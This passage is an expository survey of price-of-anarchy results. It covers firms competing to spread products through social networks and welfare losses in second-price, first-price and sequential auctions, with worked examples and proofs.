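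Each firm's payoff is the expected number of people who end up with its product, including its seeds. The social objective is the expected total for both firms, so the price of anarchy is the highest total that the two sets of seeds could produce, divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. Goyal and colleagues interpret it as the factor by which a merger would raise total adoption, since a merged firm would place all the seeds to win as many customers as possible. Such a merger would help customers, provided that either product is useful to them, but only because the model leaves out prices, whereas a merger in a Cournot duopoly hurts them.

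### Two firms in the wrong community

Suppose each firm has one seed, and the network consists of two separate communities, one with 10 people and one with 100. Each community has two influencers, who both influence everyone else in it. Nobody else has any influence, and each person decides once.

If f is linear, a firm that seeds an influencer in the large community expects 1 + 98/2 = 50 customers when its rival seeds elsewhere. If the rival seeds the other influencer there, all 100 people adopt and each firm again expects 50. In the small community, a firm expects 5 customers whether or not its rival is there too. Both firms therefore choose the large community, everyone in it adopts, and the price of anarchy is 1.

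Now let f(x) = x⁵. One influencer out of two then persuades 1/32 of their followers, while two persuade everyone. The table gives each firm's expected number of customers, with Red's first. If both firms choose the same community, they seed different influencers.

| | Blue: small community | Blue: large community |
|---|---|---|
| **Red: small community** | 5, 5 | 1.25, 4.06 |
| **Red: large community** | 4.06, 1.25 | 50, 50 |

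Both firms choosing the large community is still an equilibrium, but so is both choosing the small one, because a firm that switched to the large community alone would get 4.06 customers instead of 5. The price of anarchy is 10 and the price of stability is 1. Goyal and colleagues found that both firms choosing the small community is an equilibrium whenever f(1/2) is below 1/25, since a firm that switched alone would then get 1 + 98 × f(1/2) customers, which is less than 5.

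The price of anarchy depends on the network as well as on f. If all 110 people belong to one community with two influencers, the firms seed both, everyone adopts, and the price of anarchy is 1 for either function. Goyal and Kearns therefore looked for functions that keep the ratio low in every network.

### Why the ratio is at most 4 when f is concave

The price of anarchy is at most 4 in any network if f is concave and g is linear. The proof uses two facts about how the products spread.

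A rival never helps a firm if the adoption function f is concave and f(0) = 0. Suppose that fractions a and b of a person's neighbours have adopted Red and Blue respectively. The person adopts Red with probability f(a + b) × a/(a + b). Because f(x)/x never rises as x grows, this probability is at most f(a), the probability of adopting Red if Blue had no customers.

To extend this from one decision to a whole network, we run the process twice with the same Red seeds, once with Blue and once without. For each decision we draw a random number z between 0 and 1 and use it in both runs. With Blue present, the person adopts Red if z is below f(a + b) × a/(a + b), adopts Blue if z lies between that and f(a + b), and otherwise adopts nothing. Without Blue, the person adopts Red if z is below f of the fraction of neighbours who have Red in that run. At the first decision, anyone who adopts Red with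 Blue present also adopts it without Blue. Red therefore has at least as many customers in the run without Blue. This can only raise its chance at the next decision in that run, so the same holds at every later decision. Each run on its own has the correct probabilities, so Red's expected number of customers is at least as high without Blue as with it.

Total adoption never falls when a rival joins. A person adopts one of the products with probability f(a + b), which depends only on how many neighbours have adopted and rises with that number. If we again use the same random numbers in both runs, everyone who adopts when Red is alone also adopts one of the products when Blue is present.

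Let T be the total at an equilibrium and OPT the highest possible total. Let R* be the number of customers Red would expect from its optimal seeds if Blue had no seeds, and B* the same for Blue. Because a rival's seeds never increase a firm's expected number of customers, OPT is at most R* + B*, so at least one of them, say R*, is at least OPT/2.

Suppose Red alone switches from its equilibrium seeds to its optimal ones. The total is then at least R*, because adding Blue's seeds never lowers it. Blue's part of this total is at most what Blue's equilibrium seeds would bring in if Red had none, which is at most T. Red therefore gets at least R* − T after switching. At an equilibrium Red does not gain by switching, so it already gets at least this much, and

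T ≥ R* − T ≥ OPT/2 − T.

So OPT is at most 4T. We get a tighter bound by using both firms' options to switch. At the equilibrium, Red gets at least R* − T and Blue gets at least B* − T. Adding these gives T ≥ OPT − 2T, so the ratio is at most 3.

Some nonlinear selection functions also satisfy the proof's requirements. Goyal and colleagues showed that the limit of 4 holds when f(x) = xʳ, with r at most 1, and the firms' chances of winning a person are in proportion to their numbers of adopting neighbours raised to any power s from r to 1. If r and s are both 1/2, for example, a firm with four times as many adopting neighbours as its rival is only twice as likely to win the person. If f were linear, the same selection function would let a small firm benefit from a large rival. With a tenth of the neighbours on Red and four tenths on Blue, Red would win the person with probability 1/2 × 1/3,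 or about 0.17, compared with 0.1 if Blue had no customers.

### How slight convexity removes the limit

If f(x) = xʳ with r above 1, a rival can help a firm even when g is linear. In the large community above, Red gets 50 customers with Blue beside it and 4 without. Goyal and Kearns proved that for every such r, the price of anarchy has no upper bound across networks. Goyal and colleagues then proved the same for the price of stability.

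Their proof uses a network of layers in which everyone in one layer influences everyone in the next, and people decide layer by layer. If a fraction x of the first layer adopts, the fraction in the second layer is about xʳ, and in the third it is about xʳ raised to the power r. In general, l layers after the first, the fraction is about x to the power rˡ. The effect of even a slight convexity therefore grows with each layer. The table shows the case where nine tenths of the first layer adopts.

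| Further layers | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 90% | 76% |
| 20 | 99% | 90% | 49% |
| 30 | 99.6% | 90% | 16% |
| 40 | 99.8% | 90% | 0.8% |

Suppose r = 1.1, Red has one seed and Blue has nine. A large community has ten people in its top layer, followed by 47 layers, each big enough that the fraction of people who adopt stays close to its expected value. The final layer has N people, far more than all the layers above combined. If the firms seed all ten people at the top, everyone adopts, but if they seed only nine of them, fewer than 1 in 10,000 people in the final layer adopt. Ten seeds are too few to have much effect in the lower layers.

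A separate small community has one influencer with slightly more than N/10 followers. The optimum places all ten seeds at the top of the large community, for a total of about N customers. But Red has one of the ten seeds, so it expects N/10 customers from the large community and can get slightly more by being the only firm to seed the influencer.

Red does best to seed the influencer whatever Blue does. If Blue puts all nine seeds in the top layer of the large community, Red prefers the influencer for the reason just given. If Blue does anything else, Red's seed cannot fill the top layer, so Red would get almost nothing in the large community, compared with at least N/100 from seeding the influencer. When Red seeds the influencer, Blue cannot fill the top layer, so its best reply is to put all nine seeds on the influencer too. Even the ninth seed raises Blue's share of the small community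 from 8/9 to 9/10, a gain of about N/900, while all nine seeds together could win no more than about N/10,000 in the large community.

The only equilibrium therefore has a total of about N/10, and both the price of anarchy and the price of stability are about 10. With K seeds for Blue and K + 1 people at the top, the ratio is about K + 1, which grows without limit as K increases.

For f(x) = xʳ and linear g, the threshold is therefore exactly r = 1. The price of anarchy is at most 4 in every network when r ≤ 1, but when r > 1, even the best equilibrium can be worse than the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor in the worst network. For r = 1.1, this construction needs dozens of layers to reach a ratio of 10, and in a network where products spread only a few steps, such slight convexity changes the fractions very little.

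The price of anarchy also doesn't measure how the firms divide the market. Suppose three influencers each influence everyone else, and Red has one seed while Blue has two. If each influencer gets one seed, everyone adopts, which is optimal. With linear g, Red gets a third of the customers. If g strongly favours the majority, with g(1/3) = 1/100, Red gets 1%. This is an equilibrium if f(2/3) = 1/25, because Red would not win more customers by moving to one of Blue's influencers. Goyal and colleagues define the budget multiplier as the ratio of the firms' customers divided by the ratio of their seeds, which here is 99/2, or about 50. They proved that it is at most 2 in pure equilibria when f is concave and g is linear, and that it can be arbitrarily large if g favours the majority even slightly.

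### Valid utility games

The proof of the limit of 4, or 3 with both firms' options, uses only the fact that f(x)/x never rises. A concave f also gives diminishing returns, which lower the limit to 2. The proof of the limit of 2 works for a broad class of games that Adrian Vetta introduced in 2002.

In a valid utility game, each player chooses a set of elements, such as places to open a shop or people to seed. The welfare W depends on the combined set of elements the players choose, is zero if that set is empty, and never falls when a player adds an element. The game must also meet three conditions.

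- W is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns: an element adds at least as much to a set as it adds to any larger set containing it.
- Each player earns at least what they add, which is W with their elements minus W without them.
- The players' payoffs total no more than W.

Vetta proved that the price of anarchy is at most 2. The proof below is the two-player case of a version in *Bounding Inefficiency of Equilibria in Continuous Actions Games using Submodularity and Curvature* by Sessa, Kamgarpour and Krause (2019). Let s₁ and s₂ be the players' choices at an equilibrium, E the set of elements in either choice, o₁ and o₂ the players' choices in the optimum, and uᵢ player i's payoff.

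| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| W(E) ≥ u₁(s₁, s₂) + u₂(s₁, s₂) | The payoffs total no more than the welfare. |
| ≥ u₁(o₁, s₂) + u₂(s₁, o₂) | Neither player gains by switching alone. |
| ≥ [W(o₁ ∪ s₂) − W(s₂)] + [W(s₁ ∪ o₂) − W(s₁)] | Each player earns at least what they add. |
| ≥ [W(E ∪ o₁) − W(E)] + [W(E ∪ o₁ ∪ o₂) − W(E ∪ o₁)] | Returns diminish, and E contains both s₁ and s₂. |
| = W(E ∪ o₁ ∪ o₂) − W(E) | The two middle terms cancel. |
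| ≥ W(o₁ ∪ o₂) − W(E) | Adding elements never lowers the welfare. |

Moving W(E) to the left gives 2W(E) ≥ W(o₁ ∪ o₂), so the optimal value of W is at most twice its equilibrium value. This is a smoothness proof with λ = μ = 1, so the bound also holds for players who randomise or learn.

The price of anarchy can reach 2 with only two players. Suppose there are two elements, a and b, each worth 1 once somebody takes it. Player 1 can take either element, player 2 can take a or nothing, and each player earns exactly the value they add to the total.

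| | Player 2: a | Player 2: nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: a** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1: b** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

If player 1 takes a and player 2 takes nothing, the welfare is 1. This is an equilibrium because player 1 would also earn 1 from b, and player 2 would add nothing by taking a. The optimum has a welfare of 2, with player 1 on b and player 2 on a. Both players are indifferent at the bad equilibrium, as in the worst congestion games. Player 1 would prefer b if they thought player 2 might take a.

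### Turning the network into a valid utility game

He and Kempe (2013), in *Price of Anarchy for the N-Player Competitive Cascade Game*, showed that competition between Red and Blue is a valid utility game when f is concave and g is linear. Welfare is the total number of customers who adopt, and the elements are the seeds. The firms' payoffs add up to this total, and each firm earns at least what it adds to the total. Red adds the total minus the number of customers Blue would win alone. Blue would win at least as many customers alone as it does against Red, so Red adds at most the number of customers it wins.

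Diminishing returns are harder to prove. For a single person, they follow directly from the concavity of f. If the person has four neighbours and f(x) = √x, the first neighbour to adopt raises the person's chance of adopting by 0.50, the second by 0.21, the third by 0.16 and the fourth by 0.13. He and Kempe had to prove that seeds also have diminishing returns across the whole network.

Goyal and Kearns first noted that total adoption does not depend on which product people choose, so the two products can count as one. For a single product, a theorem of Mossel and Roch (2010) guarantees that total adoption has diminishing returns in the seeds if each person's chance of adopting has diminishing returns in the neighbours who have adopted. But in Mossel and Roch's model, each person draws one random threshold at the start and adopts as soon as f exceeds it, whereas in Goyal and Kearns's model,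 a person draws a new random number at each chance to decide.

He and Kempe resolved this by copying the whole network once for each decision. In each copy, the person whose turn it is decides based on their neighbours in the previous copy, and everyone else keeps their previous state. Each copy of a person then decides at most once, so one threshold per copy is enough, and the theorem applies. To let firms put several seeds on the same person, they added a layer of extra people, each representing one seed that one firm could place.

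The price of anarchy is therefore at most 2 instead of 4. This bound holds for any number of firms and any network, and for coarse correlated equilibria as well as Nash equilibria.

### How close two firms come to 2

He and Kempe showed that no bound below 2 holds for every number of firms. In their example, N firms have one seed each, and a person adopts if at least one neighbour has. One influencer has N followers, and N other people have no connections. A firm gets (N + 1)/N customers if it shares the influencer with all the other firms and only 1 if it seeds anyone else, so every firm seeds the influencer and the total is N + 1. The optimum puts one seed on the influencer and the rest on unconnected people, for a total of 2N. The ratio is 2N/(N + 1), which approaches 2 as N grows but is only 4/3 for two firms.

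In other networks, the ratio for two firms is closer to 2. Suppose one influencer and their followers make up a group of 2m + 1 people, and a second influencer and their followers make up a group of m. If both firms seed the larger group's influencer, each expects m + 1/2 customers, and neither gains by moving to the smaller group, which would give it only m. Together they get 2m + 1 customers, instead of the 3m + 1 they would get by seeding different influencers, so the ratio approaches 3/2 as m grows. This holds for every switching function, because each follower has only one neighbour.

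In a slightly deeper network, the ratio approaches 2. As before, one adopting neighbour is enough to persuade a person, but everyone now has two chances to decide, over two rounds. Influencer S influences two groups, P₁ and P₂, of 11 people each. Influencer O₁ influences a group Q₁ of 10 people, one of whom influences everyone in P₁. Influencer O₂ has a similar group Q₂, one of whom influences everyone in P₂. Each firm has one seed.

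| | Blue: S | Blue: O₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Red: S** | 11.5, 11.5 | 23, 11 |
| **Red: O₁** | 11, 23 | 22, 22 |

If the firms seed O₁ and O₂, the products reach the Q groups in the first round and the P groups in the second, for a total of 44. But a firm that seeds S reaches both P groups in the first round, before its rival can. Seeding S is therefore better whatever the other firm does, as with confessing in the prisoner's dilemma, and the firms end up with 23 customers between them. No other seed is better than S for either firm. The ratio is 44/23, or about 1.91. With m people in each Q group and m + 1 in each P group, it is

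(4m + 4)/(2m + 3),

which is 1.99 for m = 100. The limit of 2 therefore cannot be lowered even for two firms with one seed each, and because this is the only equilibrium, the price of stability can also be almost 2.

### Less overlap, lower losses

The loss is smaller when the firms' efforts overlap less. Sessa and colleagues measure the overlap by the curvature α, the largest fraction of its initial value that a unit of effort can lose once all other effort is in place. Returns never diminish when α is 0, and some effort can become worthless when α is 1.

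Taking curvature into account improves the last step of Vetta's proof, which includes only the welfare of the optimal choices and leaves out whatever the equilibrium choices would add. If the players' choices are amounts of money, so that equilibrium and optimal spending can be summed, the equilibrium spending adds at least (1 − α)W(E) to welfare. The limit on the price of anarchy then falls from 2 to 1 + α.

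Sessa and colleagues apply this to firms that divide advertising budgets among media channels. Suppose two firms can each spend up to 1 unit on each channel, a unit persuades each follower of the channel with probability p, and every customer follows k channels. The limit is then

2 − (1 − p)⁴ᵏ.

The exponent is 4k because the proof adds both firms' equilibrium and optimal spending, which totals up to 4 units on each of the k channels.

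| Channels per customer | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 1.99 |

If few customers see more than one effective advertisement, the firms rarely win the same people, so competition wastes little. For whole-number budgets, Maehara and two co-authors proved in 2015 that the price of anarchy is at most 2. *Offline and Online Models of Budget Allocation for Maximizing Influence Spread* (2015) showed that this limit still holds when spending more on the same person can have increasing returns, as long as spending in one place doesn't increase the gain from spending in another.

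### Without diminishing returns

Some switching functions keep the price of anarchy bounded without being concave. Suppose a person with three neighbours adopts with probability 1/2 if one of them has adopted, 2/3 if two have, and 1 if all three have. The third neighbour adds more than the second, so the function is not concave. But f(x)/x still never rises, so a rival never helps a firm.

He and Kempe left open whether the limit of 2 holds for such functions. They noted that Goyal and Kearns's method gives a limit of 2N for N firms, or 4 for two. Adding up what each firm could get by switching, as in the proof of the limit of 3, gives N + 1, or 3 for two firms. The highest possible ratio for two firms is therefore between 2 and 3.

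Sessa and colleagues proved a different bound for games that are only approximately submodular. They define η as the smallest ratio of what the players' extra efforts would add separately to what the same efforts would add together. If each player's own efforts have diminishing returns and the other two conditions of a valid utility game hold, the price of anarchy is at most (1 + η)/η, which is 2 when η = 1 and 3 when η = 1/2.

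Their limit does not help with convex switching functions, which also break the condition that each player earns at least what they add to the total. With f(x) = x⁵ in the community of 100, Blue alone would win about 4 customers. Red's arrival raises the total by about 96, but Red gets only 50 customers. A firm that receives so little of what it adds has too little incentive to join its rival in the larger community.

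### Firms that choose how much to spend

These limits all assume fixed budgets. *New Models for Competitive Contagion* (Draief, Heidari and Kearns, 2014) lets each firm buy as many seeds as it likes. A firm's profit is one unit for each customer it wins, not counting seeds, minus the cost of its seeds. The paper proves that the price of anarchy can then be arbitrarily large for almost any way the products spread, including when f is concave and g is linear.

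For example, suppose a seed costs 1/2. One influencer influences ten people, and each of these ten influences the same 11 others. The best plan is to seed only the influencer, which wins 21 customers for a profit of 20.5. In one equilibrium, however, each firm seeds all ten people in the middle. All 11 people below them adopt, so each firm expects 5.5 customers, pays 5 for its seeds and earns 0.5. If Blue seeded only x of the ten, it would expect 11x/20 customers at a cost of x/2, a profit of x/20, so it does best to seed all ten. The firms earn 1 in total, so the ratio is 20.5. Larger networks of the same kind make the ratio as high as we like.

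Vetta's proof fails here at its last step, because adding seeds costs money and can lower total profit. Draief and colleagues describe the equilibrium as a bidding war. In this example, the firms bear almost all the loss, since only the influencer ends up without a product. If the seeds are free samples, the people in the middle also receive gifts, which a ratio based on profit doesn't count. But Draief and colleagues also found that, when each seed costs a whole number of units, the number of customers beyond the seeds can be smaller than at the optimum by any factor.

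They also studied firms that, like a messaging service, receive an extra unit of payoff for each link between two of their customers. With fixed budgets, concave f and linear g, the price of anarchy is still bounded, but the bound grows with the budgets and with d, the largest number of links that any person has. When each firm has one seed, the bound is 36 + 34d, far above the bound of 2 for firms that only count customers.

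A platform that sells advertising can also change the game. In *Likes, Budgets, and Equilibria* (2025), Mandal, Agrawal and Nath study firms with equal budgets that want people to be aware of their brands and whose spending reduces their payoffs. A rule determines how the firms' spending on each person translates into that person's awareness of each brand, much as Google or Meta decides which advertisers' bids win a place on the screen. They found that the equilibrium is not always optimal, but that under certain assumptions a planner can choose the rule so that the only equilibrium maximises the firms' welfare.

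## Two bidders for one item

When two bidders compete for a single item, such as an advertising slot, a painting or a mining licence, society does best if it goes to the bidder who values it more. The seller receives whatever the winner pays, so the price cancels out and total welfare, counting the seller, equals the winner's value. The price of anarchy is the higher value divided by the winner's average value at the worst equilibrium. Papers on auctions usually report the inverse, so a ratio of 1.58 appears there as 63%.

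### When the winner pays the loser's bid

In a second-price auction, both bidders submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. Neither bidder can do better than bidding their value, because their own bid affects only whether they win, and a bid equal to their value wins exactly when the price is below that value. If both bid this way, the item goes to the bidder who values it more, so the price of stability is 1.

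However, there are other equilibria. Suppose A values the item at 10 and B values it at 1, but B bids 11 and A bids 0. B wins, pays nothing and earns 1, which is the most B can earn. A could win only by bidding more than 11 and paying 11 for something worth 10, so neither gains by changing their bid. The ratio here is 10. With values a and b, it is a/b, which has no upper limit.

B's bid of 11 deters A, and B pays nothing as long as A bids 0. Suppose instead that nobody bids more than γ times their value. If B wins a pure equilibrium with a bid of y, then y must be at least a, since otherwise A could bid a, win, and pay only y. But y is at most γb, so a/b is at most γ. If bidders may go 20% above their values, the ratio is at most 1.2. If they may not exceed their values, γ is 1 and the item always goes to the bidder who values it more.

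This last result also holds when the bidders don't know each other's values or when they randomise their bids. A bidder who sometimes lost to a rival with a lower value would gain by always bidding their own value, since they would then win those auctions at a profit and never lose money in the others.

The guarantee is weaker when several items are sold. Suppose item 1 is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, item 2 is worth 1 to A and 2 to B, and each bidder wants only one item. If A bids 1 for item 2, B bids 1 for item 1, and their other bids are 0, each gets the less valuable item for free and earns 1. Either could switch to the better item, but would pay 1 for it and still earn 1. The best allocation is worth 4 in total and this one is worth 2, so the ratio is 2 although nobody overbids. Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026) prove in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* that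 2 is also the upper limit for second-price auctions that sell several items at once.

### Is it reasonable to rule out overbidding?

Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, call overbidding "highly unnatural" because a bid above one's value never does better than a truthful bid and sometimes does worse. If A bid 5 instead of 0 in the example above, B would pay 5 for an item worth 1. This risk is a good reason to ignore the bad equilibrium in a single sale between bidders who are unsure of each other.

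The argument is weaker when the same bidders meet repeatedly. A bidder who has overbid for months without losing money has no experience that would teach them to stop. Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, also point out that bidders who are thinking about later sales have a reason to signal through their bids. And a seller can't enforce a rule against overbidding, because the seller doesn't know the bidders' values. The ratio of 1 depends entirely on the assumption that bidders will choose not to overbid.

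### When the winner pays their own bid

In a first-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. This removes the costless threat. Suppose both values are known, and B, with the lower value b, wins a pure equilibrium with a bid of y. Then y is at most b, since B would otherwise do better by bidding 0. But A could bid slightly more than y and make a profit, so this isn't an equilibrium. In every pure equilibrium, A wins. Both bidders bid the same number between b and a, and A wins the tie. (If the auction's rules gave ties to B, A would have to bid a cent more, and there would be no exact equilibrium.)

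Feldman and colleagues proved that mixed and correlated equilibria are efficient too. Coarse correlated equilibria, which describe players with low regret, need not be. For example, suppose the item is worth 1 to A and nothing to B, and both always submit the same random bid. With probability 1/e, this bid is 0 and B wins. Otherwise it is higher and A wins. The probability that it is at most x is

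1/(e(1 − x)), for x from 0 to 1 − 1/e.

If A instead always bid some fixed x in this range, A would win with this probability and earn 1 − x for each win, for an average of 1/e. A already earns 1/e on average, and B can't earn anything, so neither gains by switching to a fixed bid. Average welfare is 1 − 1/e, so the ratio is e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

B overbids in this example. Feldman and colleagues found that if neither player overbids, the highest ratio is about 1.23, and that two bidders are enough to reach it.

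Learners do better if they meet a stricter condition called no swap regret, which means they would not have gained by replacing every use of one bid with another. Play between such learners approaches a correlated equilibrium. Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026) show in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* that, when bids must be multiples of 1/k, the seller's average revenue is within about 3/k + ε of the lower of the two values after a number of rounds proportional to k⁵/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. This guarantee covers only the seller's revenue, so it gives no constant for the price of anarchy.

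### When the bidders don't know each other's values

A bidder in a first-price auction has to bid below their value to earn anything, and how far below depends on how they expect the rival to bid. A strategy here is a rule that turns a value into a bid. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, each bidder's rule gives them the highest expected payoff against the other's rule.

If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, both bidders bid half their value, and the higher value wins. More generally, whenever both values come independently from the same distribution, the auction has only one equilibrium, and it is efficient. When the distributions differ, the equilibrium can be inefficient, because the stronger bidder bids further below their value and so risks losing to a bidder who values the item less.

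Suppose A always values the item at 1. B values it at 0.5 with probability 0.3 and at 0 otherwise, and only B knows which. Ties at 0 go to A. The following bids are an equilibrium.

- A bids 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise some amount up to 0.3. The probability that A's bid is at most x is 0.2/(0.5 − x).
- B bids 0 when the item is worth nothing to B, and some amount up to 0.3 when it is worth 0.5. Over both cases, the probability that B's bid is at most x is 0.7/(1 − x).

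If A bids x, A wins with probability 0.7/(1 − x) and earns 1 − x, which averages 0.7 for every x up to 0.3. If B has a value of 0.5 and bids x, B wins with probability 0.2/(0.5 − x) and earns 0.5 − x, which averages 0.2 over the same range. Bidding above 0.3 wins for certain but earns less, so neither bidder can gain by changing their bid.

A could win every time by bidding 0.3, but earns just as much by bidding 0 and winning only when B isn't interested. As a result, B wins about 64% of the auctions in which B's value is 0.5, or 19% of all auctions. Each of these wins lowers welfare by 0.5, so average welfare is 0.903 and the ratio is 1.11.

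The table gives the ratio for this auction and four others with two bidders. The second is an old example of William Vickrey's, which *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2017) uses to show how quickly the equilibrium formulas become complicated. The third and fourth are from *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022).

| A's value | B's value | Ratio |
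|---|---|---|
| anything from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| anything from 0 to 2 | anything from 0 to 1 | 1.02 |
| always 2 | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| always 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 1.04 |
| always 1 | 0.5 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0 | 1.11 |

In Vickrey's example, B is the weaker bidder and bids more aggressively. B bids 0.46 when its value is 0.8, while A bids only 0.43 when its value is 1, so B wins even though A values the item more. In the third auction, A always bids 1, which B can never profitably beat. If A's value is lowered from 2 to 1, the auction becomes inefficient and B wins a quarter of the time.

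### A proof that the ratio is at most e/(e − 1)

Equilibria like these are hard to calculate even for two bidders. With the smoothness method, we avoid the calculation by choosing one alternative bid for each player. In an auction, we count the seller's revenue as part of welfare, and the alternative bid should earn the player a lot unless the rival's bid is high, in which case the seller's revenue is already high.

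Take a bidder with value v whose rival bids p. Bidding v/2 earns v/2 if p is below v/2 and nothing otherwise, so it always earns at least v/2 − p. Roughgarden and colleagues use this bid to prove a limit of 2. A random bid does better. Let the bidder choose x between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v with density

f(x) = 1/(v − x).

The total probability is ln v − ln(v/e) = 1, as it should be. A winning bid of x earns v − x, so the density cancels the profit, and every winning stretch of bids adds exactly its own length to the average payoff. The winning bids run from p up to (1 − 1/e)v. The average payoff is therefore (1 − 1/e)v − p if this is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is always at least

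(1 − 1/e)v − p.

Syrgkanis and Tardos use this bid in their proof. Suppose first that the values are known and that a is the higher one, and let R be the seller's average revenue at the equilibrium.

1. A gains nothing by switching to the random bid, so A's payoff is at least (1 − 1/e)a minus B's average bid.
2. B's bid is never more than the winning bid, so B's average bid is at most R, and A's payoff is at least (1 − 1/e)a − R.
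3. B's payoff is at least 0, because B can always bid 0.
4. Welfare is the two payoffs plus R, so it is at least (1 − 1/e)a.

The price of anarchy is therefore at most 1/(1 − 1/e) = e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

If the values are private, A doesn't know whose is higher, but both bidders can still consider the random bid because it depends only on a bidder's own value and never loses money. For every pair of values, their payoffs from switching to it total at least (1 − 1/e) times the higher value, minus the winning bid. Averaging over all pairs gives the same limit.

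Like other smoothness proofs, this one doesn't require the players to have reached a Nash equilibrium, and it also doesn't require their values to be independent. The limit can't be lower in a result this general, because the coarse correlated equilibrium above reaches it, as do some Bayes–Nash equilibria with correlated values.

### The exact limit for independent values

When the values are independent, the proof sets a higher limit on the ratio than necessary. If the bidder with the lower value wins, the proof counts that bidder's value as no more than the price they pay, although they must also be making a profit. *An Improved Welfare Guarantee for First Price Auctions* (Hoy, Taggart and Wang, 2018) used independence to estimate this profit and lowered the limit to about 1.35. The worst known example, from *Price of Anarchy for Auction Revenue* (2014), had a ratio of 1.15.

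Jin and Lu proved that equilibrium welfare is always at least 1 − 1/e² of the optimum, or about 86.5%, and that no higher share holds for every auction. The price of anarchy is therefore e²/(e² − 1), or about 1.157.

Their main idea is to start from the bids. Given only the distributions of values, there may be infinitely many equilibria and no formula for any of them. Going the other way is easy. If the probability that B bids at most x is G(x), then A chooses x to maximise (v − x)G(x). Setting the derivative to zero gives A's value:

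v = x + G(x)/G′(x).

In the example where B's value is 0.5 or 0, G(x) is 0.7/(1 − x), so G(x)/G′(x) is 1 − x and v is 1, as it should be. Jin and Lu could therefore search over bid distributions and compute the values from them.

They then changed an arbitrary auction step by step, and proved that each step can be chosen so that the ratio does not fall. The process ends with one strong bidder, whose value is always 1, facing a very large number of weak ones. The only unknown left is how the strong bidder randomises, and they used calculus to find the way that makes the ratio highest. In this worst case, the strong bidder bids 0 a quarter of the time and never bids more than 1 − 4/e² (about 0.46), and no weak bidder's value is above 1 − 2/e² (about 0.73).

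### Exactly two bidders

The number of weak bidders matters because they also compete with each other. Let H(x) be the probability that the strong bidder bids at most x, and G(x) the same for the highest weak bid. A single rival who bids x must have a value of x + H/H′. In a large crowd, a weak bidder who bids x has a value of only

x + 1/(H′/H + G′/G),

because the other weak bidders push them to bid closer to their value. A crowd can therefore produce the same bids as a single rival with lower values, and society loses more whenever one of them wins.

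The limit of 1.157 applies to two bidders, but the auctions that approach it have ever more of them. Repeating the calculation with a single rival gives a two-bidder auction with a ratio of

1/(1 − (√2 − 1)³ × e^(√2 − 1)),

which is about 1.12. In this auction, the rival values the item at 0 with probability 0.627 and otherwise at some amount up to 0.633. The highest ratio for two bidders with independent values therefore lies between 1.12 and 1.157, so having only two bidders can lower the maximum loss from 13.5% of welfare to 10.8% at best.

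Choosing a better equilibrium doesn't help in the worst auctions. In *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (2022), Jin and Lu slightly changed their worst-case auction so that the bad equilibrium was the only one. The price of stability for independent values is therefore also 1.157. It falls to 1 if the players can coordinate their bids, as in a correlated equilibrium.

### Close rivals, budgets and repeated auctions

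The loss is smaller when the weaker bidder is never far behind. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, study markets in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. They assume that nobody overbids and that at least two bidders always value the item at α times the average highest value or more. Competition then keeps the winning bid above this floor, and the smoothness argument applies to the part of the value above it. Equilibrium welfare is at least

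(1 − 1/e) + α/e

of the optimum. The ratio is at most 1.58 for α = 0, 1.23 for α = 0.5 and 1.04 for α = 0.9, even if the values are correlated. However, the floor has to be reliable. If only two bidders reach it, and they do so only nine times in ten, their method gives no improvement on 1.58.

Budgets, by contrast, raise the limit. Kroll and colleagues count a bidder's value only up to their budget and find that, when several items are for sale at once, the exact limit for coarse correlated equilibria of first-price auctions rises from 1.58 to about 2.19.

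*A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (Csóka, 2026) studies people who share something without paying money, such as two research groups that need the same instrument. Each group starts with a budget of credits. The higher bidder gets the instrument for the day, and its bid is deducted from its budget. If the budgets are equal and each group's value for the instrument each day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, each group can secure an average of about 1/3 a day in the long run, whatever the other does. Together they get 2/3, the average of the higher of the two values, so no value is lost.

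In general, Csóka proves that no way of sharing could give every player more than 1.283 times their long-run equilibrium payoff. This bound compares each player's payoff only with their own equilibrium payoff, without adding up payoffs in different units, so it isn't comparable with the 1.157 for a single auction.

### Two buyers and several units in a row

Sellers often sell several units one at a time. In *The Price of Anarchy of Two-Buyer Sequential Multiunit Auctions*, Ahunbay and Vetta (2020) analyse two buyers who know each other's values and compete for identical units in a series of second-price auctions. Each buyer looks ahead, so we again work back from the last auction.

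In their example with two units, A values each unit at 10, and B values a first unit at 5 and a second at nothing. If A wins the first auction, B still wants a unit, so A pays 5 for the second. If B wins the first, A gets the second for free. A earns 10 either by buying both units at 5 each or by letting B win the first. A therefore bids only 5 in the first auction, the same as B, and B may win it. Welfare is then 15 instead of 20, a ratio of 4/3. If A's second unit is worth 9.9 instead of 10, A bids 4.9 in the first auction and B wins it for certain.

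A bidder has more reason to let the other win units when the series is longer. For example, say there are four units, each worth 1 to A, while B values a first unit at 1/2, a second at 1/3 and any more at 0. A could buy all four at 1/2 each, buy three at 1/3 each, or let B win two and then take the other two for free. Each plan earns A exactly 2. If ties go to B, B wins two units, so welfare is 2 + 5/6 instead of 4 and the ratio is 1.41. The same construction gives the following ratios.

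| Units for sale | Units A gets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 37 | 1.57 |

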